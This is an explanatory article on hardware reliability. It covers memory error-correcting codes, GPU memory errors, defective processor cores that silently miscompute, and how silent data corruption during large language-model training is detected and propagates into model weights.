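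Two transfers together supply 8 bits from each of the 18 chips, which form 16 data symbols and 2 check symbols. The check symbols are enough to correct any errors from a single chip, for the same 12.5 per cent of extra memory. Chip-level correction cut node failures from uncorrected memory errors 42-fold compared with SEC-DED on the large cluster where AMD's engineers tracked faults.

The internal correction in newer memory chips is called on-die ECC. According to *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020), manufacturers added it because single-bit errors reduce the share of chips that pass factory tests. *HARP* (2021) describes the DDR5 version as a single-error-correcting Hamming code with 8 check bits for every 128 data bits. It has no extra bit for detecting double flips, so the chip can turn two flips into three, as in the seven-bit example.

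That can make matters worse for a controller that uses SEC-DED, which would have detected two flips but often miscorrects three. *COMET*, a proposal for designing the two codes together, puts the chance that a double flip becomes a triple one above 45 per cent. It puts the chance that the controller then miscorrects the triple flip above 55 per cent, which agrees with the 56 per cent from counting syndromes. Multiplying the two chances gives about a quarter of double flips within one on-die word ending as silent corruption. Chip-level correction should prevent most of this corruption, because all three wrong bits come from the same chip.

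A GPU reads memory in blocks of about 32 bytes, and *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that current GPU memory has only 2 check bytes per block. That is half the share in server memory. HBM3, the memory in the H100, adds an on-die code that can repair a 16-bit symbol. But the circuit that drives one section of a memory row typically serves 32 bits in each access, and if it fails, all 32 can be wrong. Faults in the wiring between the stacked chips also escape the on-die code, because they corrupt the data after it leaves the protected area.

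Repairing a 32-bit error exactly can take at least 64 check bits, and a GPU memory block has 16. Ko and colleagues therefore propose protecting only the approximate size of each number. Their design would ignore errors that leave a number in roughly the right range and, after larger errors, substitute a typical value from the correct range. In simulations, a small language model kept its accuracy with up to one wrong bit per million. Memory like this would stop fewer jobs, but it would leave small changes to the weights unreported, so loaded copies would differ more from the master copy.

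### Errors that stop a job

When a GPU finds a damaged word that it can't repair, it raises an alarm. In one case on Delta in November 2024, a double-bit error on an H100 ended the running job within 11 seconds, and the machine was out of service for 19 hours. According to NVIDIA, recent GPUs are designed to limit the disruption by ending only the programs that use the damaged data, no longer using that region of memory, and replacing the faulty row with a spare. On Delta's H100s, such measures kept the GPU usable after 92 per cent of uncorrectable errors. In the remaining 8 per cent, the GPU failed to confine the error and needed a reset, but the alarm still appeared in the operators' log.

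In a population of copies, a detected error is more like a death than a mutation. The instance ends, and its replacement normally loads the weights from storage, so it doesn't inherit the damage.

Delta's H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors, one per 88,768 GPU-hours, and its A100s had 34, one per 283,271 GPU-hours. The rates per gigabyte are similar, because each H100 in this system has 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 has 40. These totals include repeated single-bit errors at the same address, which ECC corrects but NVIDIA's driver classes as uncorrectable. Such repeats account for 7 of the 24 errors on the H100s and 33 of the 34 on the A100s. If we count only double-bit errors, a terabyte of H100 memory would have one about every 16 months. A terabyte of A100 memory would have one every 44 years, but that estimate is based on a single error.

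The counts also leave out Delta's testing period, when operators were still replacing bad parts and critical errors were about ten times as frequent. The tens of thousands of uncontained memory errors in Delta's larger log probably date from that period, since the count for regular operation is only 30.

Double-bit error rates vary a lot between sites, even with the same hardware. Zhu and colleagues found over 2,500 times more of these errors per GPU on the Polaris supercomputer than on Delta. Much of the difference comes from bursts. When they count each burst as one event, their totals work out to one event per 3.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, one per 595,000 on Perlmutter and one per 333,000 on Polaris, an elevenfold range.

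The trend between memory generations is just as uncertain. Ko and colleagues, comparing data from different companies, estimate that uncorrectable errors fell from 5,600 FIT per memory device in HBM2 to 90 in HBM3. Delta's data point slightly the other way. I would not rely on either trend, because the fleets, workloads and definitions all differ. Any single rate here could be off by a factor of ten or more for another operator.

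Uncorrectable errors are less common in ordinary server memory than in GPU memory. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that they crashed 0.03 per cent of the servers in Facebook's fleet in an average month during the 2010s.

### Errors that raise no alarm

ECC logs don't record silent errors, but counting syndromes gives an idea of how easily badly damaged data can pass. Suppose a fault fills a whole 72-bit word with random bits. The word's eight check bits allow 256 syndromes. One means the word is clean and 72 point to a single flipped bit, so 73 of the 256 would not be flagged as uncorrectable.

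| Code | Data bits + check bits | What it repairs | Random damage that raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED | 64 + 8 | One bit | 29% |
| Chip-level correction | 128 + 16 | Everything from one chip | 7% |
| Single-bit repair over a GPU block | 256 + 16 | One bit | 0.4% |

The last code has proportionally fewer check bits than the others and still lets the least damage through, because it uses most of its syndromes to detect errors, though it corrects fewer as a result. Designers can also exploit patterns in real faults. NVIDIA's *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* uses neutron beams to find which bits tend to flip together, and proposes codes that cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SEC-DED, without extra check bits. The silent share of memory errors therefore depends heavily on which code a chip uses.

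No error-correcting code can fix data that were wrong before the memory controller encoded them. If a processor miscalculates a number, or a bit flips in a buffer on the way to memory, the controller computes check bits that match the wrong value. Every later read then passes the check, and scrubbing preserves the error. The code also misses a bit that flips on the way back to the processor, after the controller has checked the word.

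A fault at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, may be an example. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report it among the faults that their detection system, AEGIS, found while the company was training language models. Training has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. GPUs save some intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass and recompute others. AEGIS uses this repetition to detect faults by comparing short fingerprints of results that should be identical.

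In this case the fingerprints did not match. A 32-bit number that the GPU had saved in its HBM during the forward pass differed by one bit when the backward pass read it. ECC had not reported an error.

Working ECC always repairs a single flipped bit in a stored word, so either the ECC failed or the flip happened somewhere it did not cover. Lei and colleagues attribute the error to a fault in the HBM and suspect that ECC failed. A stray particle is an unlikely cause because every silent corruption that AEGIS detected recurred on the same GPU.

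Such faults can be hard to diagnose. In a separate test, the team rebooted a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault. The GPU then passed every offline test, but a month later the corruption returned and the tool reported the same fault again.

The ByteDance flip was the only memory fault among the eight faulty machines that the team analysed in detail; the other seven had computation errors. AEGIS had been running for 35 million GPU-hours. Over that many hours, there would be about 400 uncorrectable errors at the H100 error rate on Delta, or about 120 at the rate during Meta's Llama 3 training. This suggests very roughly one silent memory fault for every few hundred detected errors. But a single case is consistent with any rate from one silent fault per 6 million GPU-hours to one per more than a billion.

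The true rate on those machines could also be higher than AEGIS's count, because the system checked only part of the work. Its comparison would miss a bit flip that changed a weight before the forward pass, since both calculations would use the same wrong number.

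## How often do processors give wrong answers without warning?

Roughly one server processor in a thousand has a defect that sometimes makes it produce a wrong result without reporting an error. The error rate of these defective processors is much less certain. A typical one at Google gave about one wrong output per 50 days of testing, while some at Alibaba made hundreds of errors a minute.

### Defects and particle strikes

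Check bits can protect a stored number because it should not change. An arithmetic circuit produces a new number, so there is nothing to compare it with unless a second circuit repeats the calculation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that duplicating a block of logic more than doubles its area and energy use. Most processors therefore have little or no protection for their arithmetic units.

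A particle strike on an arithmetic circuit spoils one calculation, but a defect can spoil many. For example, a badly etched transistor may pass on a signal slightly too late, so the circuit records the wrong bit. Often this happens only with certain instructions, input values or temperatures. Google calls a processor core with such a defect a mercurial core (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021, *Cores that don't count*). Some defects cause errors from the first day. Others begin as weak spots that pass the factory's tests but fail within weeks or months of use, and engineers call these early-life failures.

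Whether a defect causes silent errors depends on where it is. In *Veritas*, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) expect a permanent fault in the control logic, which decodes and schedules instructions, to crash the program in most cases. The units that calculate with fractional numbers, or with many numbers at once, rarely determine what the program does next, so a program can run to the end with a wrong value from one of them.

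### The missing files

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* describes how Facebook's engineers traced one defective core. The company stored files in compressed form, and software running on many machines decompressed them on request. Before decompressing a file, the software computed its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. Occasionally the software computed a size of zero for a file that had contents, so it never wrote that file to the output database. Applications then reported missing data, but the system logs showed no fault.

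The engineers recorded every step on every machine until they could trace the failures to one machine. The errors there were intermittent because the program was using many cores at once. When the engineers restricted it to a single thread, the errors occurred consistently on core 59, but only for certain numbers.

The size calculation used a function that raises one number to the power of another. The true value of 1.1⁵³ is about 156.2, so its integer part is 156, but core 59 returned 0 every time. For 1.1⁵² it returned 142, which is correct. Other powers were also wrong, in both directions:

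| Integer part of | Answer from the faulty processor | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁻³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1³ | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 0 | 156 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 32,809 | 26,854 |

The function computes xʸ as 2 to the power of y × log₂x, which takes many machine instructions, and the engineers wanted to know which one failed. They cut 430,000 lines of machine code down to 60 that still reproduced the error. When they ran the short program on other machines in the fleet, they found more with the same problem.

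The job was a kind of copying, and one wrong number caused the software to leave whole files out of the copy, a much larger error than a few changed bits.

### Counting defective processors

Hochschild and colleagues reported a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines at Google. That doesn't give an exact share of processors, because a server can hold more than one processor and each has many cores. Facebook's 2021 paper reported that tests on hundreds of thousands of machines had found hundreds of defective processors, which could mean one in 400 or one in 4,000.

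A year later the company, by then called Meta, put the rate at one in a thousand silicon devices, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. Meta attributed these errors to the silicon and not to cosmic rays. It was looking for them with long tests on machines already out of service, for example for maintenance, and with very short tests that ran alongside normal work. The Cyber Post reports that the short tests found 70 per cent of the corruptions within 15 days. The long tests took six months to find the same ones, but they also found others. Meta (2022) recommends using both. Its engineers have continued this work, most recently in *PinDrop* (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study of silent corruption in a large fleet.

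*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact count, based on tests of more than a million of Alibaba's cloud processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. The chip maker supplied the 633 test programs and confirmed every faulty processor. The defect rate was 3.61 per 10,000 processors, or about one in 2,800. Rates for nine processor designs ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000, and newer designs were no better than older ones.

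Each processor went through three rounds of tests before entering service. The first round found 0.78 defective processors per 10,000, the second found 0.18, and the third found 2.31, nearly two-thirds of the total including those found later in service. Either the first two rounds missed most of the defects or they developed before the third. Regular testing in service found another 0.35 per 10,000, about one in 29,000.

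### What factory tests miss

Chip makers test every chip before shipping it. A defective chip that passes is called a test escape, and the industry expects at most 100 to 500 of them per million chips over their lifetime. Mitra and colleagues estimate that Google's data centres see about 5,000 per million, based on the number of chips Google had to replace. About 1,000 of those can corrupt data silently. The rate of such chips ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, with no clear improvement over four generations.

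Makers miss some defective chips partly because they regard more than a few minutes of testing per chip as impractical, whereas tests in a data centre can run for hours. They also learn little from the chips they missed. Google sends fewer than one in ten defective chips back for analysis, and the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of those. Another 29 per cent failed tests that they had passed before, which suggests early-life failure.

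On one widely used Google platform, a few days of testing before deployment found 12 per cent of the machines that had defective chips. Later tests found another 29 per cent, and checks inside important software found 10 per cent. Crashes and other suspicious events led to the remaining 49 per cent. For instance, Google may suspect a core if at least 80 per cent of a processor's operating-system crashes happen on it, with at least five crashes in 30 days across at least three different parts of the system. More than 70 per cent of the cores this rule identified turned out to corrupt data silently.

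Alibaba, by contrast, found 90 per cent of its defective processors before they entered service. But it counted only processors that failed its tests, and Wang and colleagues mention some defects that the tests could not trigger. Google also counted defects that only crashes or users revealed, as well as chips that crash without corrupting data. Counting only Google's test failures raises the share found before deployment to about 30 per cent (12 out of 41), still far below 90. The companies' tests and schedules differ too much for either percentage to serve as a general rule.

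### What sets off an error

Wang and colleagues experimented further on 27 of their faulty processors. Nineteen calculated wrongly, and the other eight failed to keep data consistent when several cores were using it. In about half of the faulty processors only one core was affected, and in the rest all of them were, though some cores failed far more often than others.

Temperature strongly affected error rates. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, well above its idle temperature of about 45°C but within the permitted range. Several days of testing below 59°C produced no errors. In six of the 27 processors, the error frequency rose exponentially with temperature. Heat also explained why one core made errors only when its neighbours were busy, since they shared a cooling system. Another processor failed a test only after a different test had heated the chip.

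Most errors in fractional numbers were small. In the common 64-bit format, 99.9 per cent of them changed the value by less than 0.02 per cent. Errors in whole numbers tended to be larger, and 40 per cent of those in 32-bit integers were larger than the correct value. A given processor also tended to flip the same bits each time it ran a given test. Copies of a system that ran on such a processor would therefore tend to acquire the same few changes repeatedly, unlike a population in which mutations arise at random places.

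The Alibaba team also concluded that heavy use of a defective instruction makes errors more likely, because the failing tests used it several orders of magnitude more often than the other tests did. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *ITHICA*. ITHICA is a tool from Stanford and Google that turns ordinary programs into hardware tests by inserting a second copy of a calculation after the original, with the same inputs, and comparing the results.

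Comparing the two results would miss an error if a defective circuit always gave the same wrong answer. On Google's defective servers, the answer usually varied because it also depended on temporary conditions inside the processor, including those left by earlier instructions. In 24 per cent of the detected errors, both results were wrong but different.

The team tried ITHICA on more than 3,000 servers that Google had withdrawn from use as suspect or known to be defective. Google's standard test programs, which check only final outputs, found 64 defective servers. The same programs with ITHICA's checks found 89, or 39 per cent more, although they missed six that the standard checks caught. Tests made from ordinary data-centre software brought ITHICA's total to 100. The 39 per cent increase can't be applied to the whole fleet because these servers were not a random sample, but it does show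 that standard checks overlook many defective machines even among the suspects. Some defects escaped every test, as six of 20 servers that had previously failed a Google or manufacturer test showed no errors.

In 13 of the 22 cases that Vavelidou and colleagues could compare, the test that found the defect was not the one that used the failing instruction most. Many failing instructions worked correctly in over 99 per cent of the places where they appeared in the program. Of the 14 servers the team studied closely, only one repeated its errors when it ran the failing instruction alone. Core 59, which failed every time on the same inputs, may have been unusually easy to diagnose.

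### From defective devices to wrong results

The figure of one in a thousand counts chips with a defect, as Dimitris Gizopoulos of the University of Athens points out on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field. He adds that nobody knows how many corrupted results occur per day or per hour. People often describe the figure as an error rate, and one post on the same blog calls it an "error occurrence rate".

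The rate of wrong results depends on four factors:

wrong results per operation = d × u × a × s

- d is the share of processors with a defect.
- u is the share of operations on such a processor that use the faulty part.
- a is the share of those uses in which the fault is active and gives a wrong value.
- s is the share of wrong values that reach the program's output without causing a crash or an alarm.

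The figure of about one in a thousand applies only to d, the share of processors that are defective. The other factors vary widely. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly ran the tests that each faulty processor had failed, error rates ranged from 0.01 to hundreds per minute. Two fleets with the same share of defective processors could therefore have error rates that differ ten-thousandfold.

Google measured the combined effect of the last three factors by running many different tests on processors already known to corrupt data and counting the wrong outputs. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 processors with one defective chip would produce about one wrong output every 51 days. A check on AI accelerators during real training work gave a similar median.

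Alibaba's error rates were higher than Google's, with about half of the combinations of processor and test producing more than one error a minute. This is probably because Alibaba timed only tests that were known to fail on that processor, while Google's figure covers many tests that may never have triggered the fault. Alibaba's number is closer to the worst case, in which a processor runs only operations that its defect corrupts.

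A processor with 50 cores that each execute 3 billion instructions a second executes 5.4 × 10¹⁴ instructions an hour. If it is defective, Google's median implies roughly one wrong output per 6.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions. Averaged over a fleet in which one processor in a thousand is defective, the rate is one per 6.6 × 10²⁰. These rates count only wrong outputs, and wrong intermediate results are more common. On the 58 servers where both methods found errors, ITHICA's checks on individual instructions typically recorded several times as many errors as the checks on final outputs.

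The estimated fleet average is probably too low, because it uses a median. A single processor that makes 100 errors a minute makes the same number of errors as seven million processors at Google's median rate. The true average therefore depends mostly on the worst few chips and how long they stay in service. Those chips are the easiest to find, so screening should reduce the number of errors much faster than the number of defective chips.

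Chatzopoulos and colleagues try to estimate the missing factors with a two-level model. The first level is the share of defective chips among five processor designs, taken from six years of testing in Meta's fleet. The second is a simulation of what a defect does. The team modelled the arithmetic units down to individual logic gates, forced one gate to output a constant 0 or 1, ran a complete program, and checked whether its output was wrong. Millions of such trials give the probability that a defect in a particular unit silently corrupts a particular program. The team converts this probability into a rate using clock speed, instructions per cycle, unit size and program running time, and then combines that rate with the share of defective chips.

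The model assumes that a faulty gate is permanently stuck, which is pessimistic because many real defects act only now and then. This assumption makes *a* too high in the formula above. The model also leaves out faults outside the arithmetic units, such as the data-consistency defects in eight of Alibaba's 27 processors. Chatzopoulos and colleagues therefore use it mainly to rank processor designs, arithmetic units and types of instruction, which requires only relative rates.

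### One in a million

Meta contrasts its figure of one in a thousand with one in a million for cosmic rays. ZenML's summary of Meta's hardware reliability work describes the second figure as one fault per million devices. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* attributes a one-in-a-million figure to fault-injection studies, in which engineers deliberately introduce errors and measure how often they corrupt a result without warning. That figure is a prediction from soft-error research, not a count of affected machines in a fleet.

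The two numbers are hard to compare because the second has no time period. Defects are lasting, so the share of chips that have one is meaningful without a time period. Particles can strike any chip at any time, so the share of chips that have been hit keeps growing. The 2021 paper also cites IBM's limit of 114 FIT for silent errors in its Power4 systems, a design from the early 2000s. At that rate, one system in a million would have a silent error within about nine hours, and one in a thousand within a year.

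Converting everything to FIT gives a fairer comparison:

| What the rate describes | FIT |
|---|---|
| Median defective processor at Google, while running tests | 820,000 |
| Average over 1,000 processors, one of them defective at that rate | 820 |
| IBM's limit for silent errors from particles in Power4 systems | 114 |

The defective processor makes silent errors at about 7,000 times IBM's rate, but the fleet average is only about seven times higher than IBM's. A real fleet's average could be much higher than that, since a few very bad chips can produce more errors than all the others combined. IBM's number is an old design target, and modern processors may do better or worse. Particle strikes are still the main known source of silent errors on the 999 processors without a defect.

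## How often is AI training corrupted, and how much of it is caught?

Companies that train large models report silent corruption about once per 1.5 to 3.5 million GPU-hours. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that is once every week or two. The true rate is higher, because most corrupted calculations don't visibly disturb the job. These errors can end up in the weights, which every later copy inherits.

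### What the operators counted

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Ma, Pei and colleagues, reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta logged 419 interruptions in total, so silent corruption accounted for 1.4 per cent of them. The job used about 20.7 million GPU-hours (16,000 × 54 × 24), which works out to one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

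Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Ma and colleagues cite this estimate without giving the number of chips, so the rate per chip-hour is unknown. If Google used 10,000 chips, the rate would be one event per 1.7 to 3.4 million chip-hours.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of 678 interruptions to a newer Meta job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs. It attributes 37 of them, or 5.5 per cent, to numerical faults or silent corruption. Interruptions of all kinds occurred 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, so the 678 interruptions represent about 295,000 server-days, or 57 million GPU-hours if each server had the usual eight GPUs. That gives one numerical fault or silent corruption per 1.5 million GPU-hours. These faults made up four times as large a share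 of interruptions as in the Llama 3 job, but their rate per GPU-hour was only a little over twice as high, because other interruptions had become rarer.

Lei and colleagues report that ByteDance's detection system, AEGIS, found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible failure.

| Job | Events counted | GPU-hours per event | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
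| Llama 3 | 6 interruptions from silent corruption | 3.5 million | 14 days |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions from numerical faults or silent corruption | 1.5 million | 6 days |
| ByteDance with AEGIS | 18 incidents of silent corruption | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| ByteDance with AEGIS | 3 incidents with visible failures | 12 million | 7 weeks |

AEGIS's rate is about 500 FIT per GPU. The earlier estimate for server processors was 820 FIT, averaged over a fleet with one defective chip in a thousand. The two figures are similar in size, though they count different things.

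Incidents outnumber faulty machines because a defective GPU can corrupt several jobs before anyone removes it. Meta traced all 37 interruptions in its newer job to seven servers. At ByteDance, 13 of the 18 incidents happened in the first half of the deployment. As engineers removed the faulty GPUs, the rate fell from one incident per 1.3 million GPU-hours to one per 3.5 million.

The rate is unlikely to fall to zero, because GPUs continue to develop defects while in use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, tracked confirmed cases at ByteDance. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of them. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, a further 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made them more and more often. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes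 the electrical resistance of the circuits.

### Why these rates are lower bounds

If ByteDance had counted only visible failures, it would have reported one event per 12 million GPU-hours and missed five-sixths of its incidents. Meta counted only interruptions, so it probably missed many errors too. Multiplying Meta's count by six wouldn't reliably correct for this, because the two companies have different GPUs and test them differently.

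Training software commonly checks for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), but hardware errors rarely produce either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and forced single gates to output a constant 0 or 1. Of about 600 million corrupted values, only 1.01 per cent were NaN or infinite. Roughly half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary but incorrect numbers. The share of incidents that these checks catch is probably higher than 1 per cent, because one incident can corrupt many values and a single NaN spreads to later calculations.

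Engineers also watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, but corrupted values change it only slightly. Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a training job by 1 or 10 per cent. At first, the loss differed by less than 5 per cent from that of an undisturbed run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

Even AEGIS's count is incomplete, because it runs its slowest checks on only a sample of the calculations and does not cover some simple operations outside the model's main layers. When Lei and colleagues investigated unexplained failures, they found one more faulty GPU, whose errors were in those uncovered operations. They also periodically repeated whole training tasks, which revealed no others, but they caution that very rare errors could have escaped both methods.

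### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A checksum can test the product without repeating the multiplication. Write **1** for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, and the rules of matrix arithmetic guarantee that

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side multiplies A by B, then sums each row of the result. The right side sums each row of B first, then multiplies A by the resulting column.

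Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column (11, 15) gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, the same totals. If a faulty circuit had produced 54 instead of 50, the second row would have added up to 97 instead of 93, which would have shown that the error was in that row.

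The check takes little compute because it replaces one of the matrices with a column. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ multiplications, while multiplying one of them by a column takes only 4,096². The check would miss two errors that cancel out within a row, but this should be rare.

Rounding is a bigger problem. Training usually stores numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a number near 100 is rounded to the nearest half. If a row holds 2,048 such numbers, its sum is about 200,000, and the rounding errors typically add up to 6 or 7, which is enough to hide an error of 5 from a faulty circuit. Engineers have to allow some mismatch, because otherwise healthy GPUs would set off constant false alarms. In a 32-bit format, the same rounding errors would be about 65,000 times smaller.

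GPU matrix circuits take 16-bit inputs, add up the products in 32 bits, and round to 16 bits only at the end. AEGIS avoids most of the rounding by computing its checksum from the 32-bit totals. In tests, this method caught nearly all artificial errors about as large as the typical 32-bit mismatch. Checksums of the rounded numbers did as well only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger. Lei and colleagues never managed to locate a real fault using those checksums.

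AEGIS treats a calculation with a mismatch as suspicious and saves the row with the largest mismatch, along with the inputs needed to compute it again. When the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data, AEGIS repeats that part of the calculation and compares the two results bit by bit. It reports corruption only if the results differ. AEGIS doubles the permitted mismatch after an alarm and shrinks it again after a quiet period.

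A similar check covers attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. One step of the backward pass computes dV = PᵀdO, where dO and dV are matrices of gradients. Because each row of P adds up to 1, each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO. Several earlier calculations produce P, and an error in any of them can break this equality, so one comparison tests them all.

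Checksums miss some defective GPUs, however precise the arithmetic. Ma and colleagues ran 32-bit checksums on 15 servers that had failed a cloud operator's tests for silent corruption, and only one server triggered frequent alarms. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao infer in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) that the faults in the other servers were outside the matrix circuits.

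### Comparing repeated calculations

AEGIS found 12 of its 18 incidents by comparing repeated calculations and the other six with checksums and related warnings. GPUs compute some forward-pass results again during the backward pass, and AEGIS makes a fingerprint of each version using XOR, which records whether the number of 1s in each bit position is odd or even. If the software performs its additions in the same order both times, rounding has the same effect on both versions and the fingerprints must match exactly.

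This method also covers operations that have no simple checksum, such as the normalisation steps between layers. If the GPU repeats a chain of operations, AEGIS only needs to fingerprint the last result, since an error earlier in the chain will normally change that result. But the method can't check calculations that the job performs only once, and it would miss a defect that produced the same wrong answer both times.

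The errors ByteDance saw were intermittent. On one faulty GPU, engineers trained the same small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run gave a different loss. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct result was about −10²¹, and the wrong ones were nearly zero, large with the wrong sign, or infinite. The GPU gave wrong answers only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

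### Replaying the job

Some corruption is noticed only when a job goes wrong, and the cause is often hard to recognise because a hardware error can look like a software bug. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU miscalculated a remainder, and the program later crashed at a line of code that was correct. In another, engineers restarted a job ten times from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state). The loss jumped in six of the runs, but not always at the same step, whereas a software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time.

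Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, a system that replays a corrupted training job with the same model, data and software to find the faulty GPU. Generic stress tests often miss faults that depend on particular operations and input values. Of three defective GPUs that the team tested in detail, one made errors in 32-bit arithmetic only when its inputs were within certain ranges. Close monitoring can also hide a fault. Two of the GPUs made fewer errors when the team recorded their calculations in detail, probably because the recording changed the timing.

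A replay is useful only if healthy GPUs produce identical results. Ordinary training does not guarantee this because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, which can change with network traffic. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of calculations and messages during normal training. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

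In the first of its two phases, SDCHunter loads the last checkpoint, divides the cluster into two halves, and gives both the same data. Each group of GPUs passes its results to the next group, and SDCHunter compares fingerprints of those results between the halves. If they differ and it isn't clear which half is right, a third set of healthy machines repeats the work. This phase takes fewer than 100 training steps and finds the suspicious group within hours. Once engineers isolate that group, training resumes within an hour.

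In the second phase, the suspicious group and a healthy group rerun the faulty step outside the main job. This time SDCHunter compares the intermediate results layer by layer. The first difference shows which operation failed and on which GPU. Engineers then repeat the same work on that GPU until the error returns.

The last step can take a long time. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and measured how often replaying the work that had triggered an alarm gave a wrong result. The frequency ranged from every replay to one in 100 million. They estimate that if a fault shows up in one step in 10,000, the usual method of repeating the job on different sets of machines would use as much computing as three training runs. SDCHunter uses less because it narrows the search before the long repetitions begin. But it starts only after someone has noticed a problem, so it misses errors that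 leave the job running normally.

### What the methods cost and miss

The two ByteDance teams compared their systems with other methods. Except in the last two rows, the shares are of GPUs that ByteDance had already confirmed as defective.

| Method | Faulty GPUs found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's diagnostics, AEGIS study | 2 of 8 | Hours per test |
| Manufacturer's diagnostics, SDCHunter study | 30% | GPUs out of service during the test |
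| Watching the loss and the size of the gradients | 25% | Practically none |
| Checking the optimiser's stored values against calculated limits | 50% | About 1% more time |
| AEGIS | 8 of 8 | 0.86% in production, up to 2.6% with every check on |
| SDCHunter, artificial errors | 91% | Under 4% during a replay |
| Saving and comparing every intermediate value, artificial errors | 100% | More than ten times slower |

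The diagnostics caught only two of the eight faulty machines partly because ByteDance stress-tests all its GPUs before training, so these eight had already passed one round of tests. In earlier work at the company, the diagnostics detected about 70 per cent of faulty GPUs, and Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to this screening. A mixed group of new GPUs would probably include more faults that are easy to find.

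AEGIS's perfect score has a similar weakness. It had ten attempts at each of eight machines that ByteDance already knew had shown silent corruption, so the sample could not have included a machine whose fault no method had ever triggered. SDCHunter likewise found every GPU in its own set of confirmed cases, so its 91 per cent score on artificial errors is a better guide to how much it misses.

### How a wrong gradient reaches every copy

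A large training job divides its data among many replicas of the model. Each replica holds the same weights and may itself occupy many GPUs. For every weight, each replica calculates a gradient, a number that indicates how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The replicas then average their gradients over the network. In the simplest form of training, they all make the same update:

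new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient.

Suppose there are N replicas, and a faulty GPU makes one replica's gradient for some weight too large by δ. The average is then too large by δ/N. Every replica uses that average, so all N make the same wrong change to the weight, and their weights still agree to the last bit. Some operators compare checksums of the weights between replicas to find faulty hardware, but Altenbernd and colleagues note that this doesn't cover errors that arise before the replicas combine their gradients.

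With a thousand replicas, averaging makes an error in one of them a thousand times smaller, but the largest errors can still outweigh the correct gradient. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in matrix calculations on a single GPU, some errors in the backward pass raised the overall size of the gradient from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Clipping, a common safeguard, shrinks the whole gradient if it is too large. This limits the damage, but it also shrinks the correct parts almost to nothing, so the step consists mostly of the error. Many training methods also keep a running average of past gradients, and with the usual setting the error still has 35 per cent of its original weight in that average ten steps later (0.9¹⁰).

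Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and found the fault there.

If nobody notices such an error, the next checkpoint includes it, and so do the finished weights, which become the master copy. Error-correcting memory, checksums and reloading can't repair it, because the wrong values match the file that the operator considers correct.

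Every copy of the finished model inherits any error introduced during training, so the error creates no differences among those copies. It makes the whole family of copies differ from the model that healthy hardware would have produced. When developers separately retrain copies of one model, the resulting families can differ because each retraining job is exposed to its own hardware faults.

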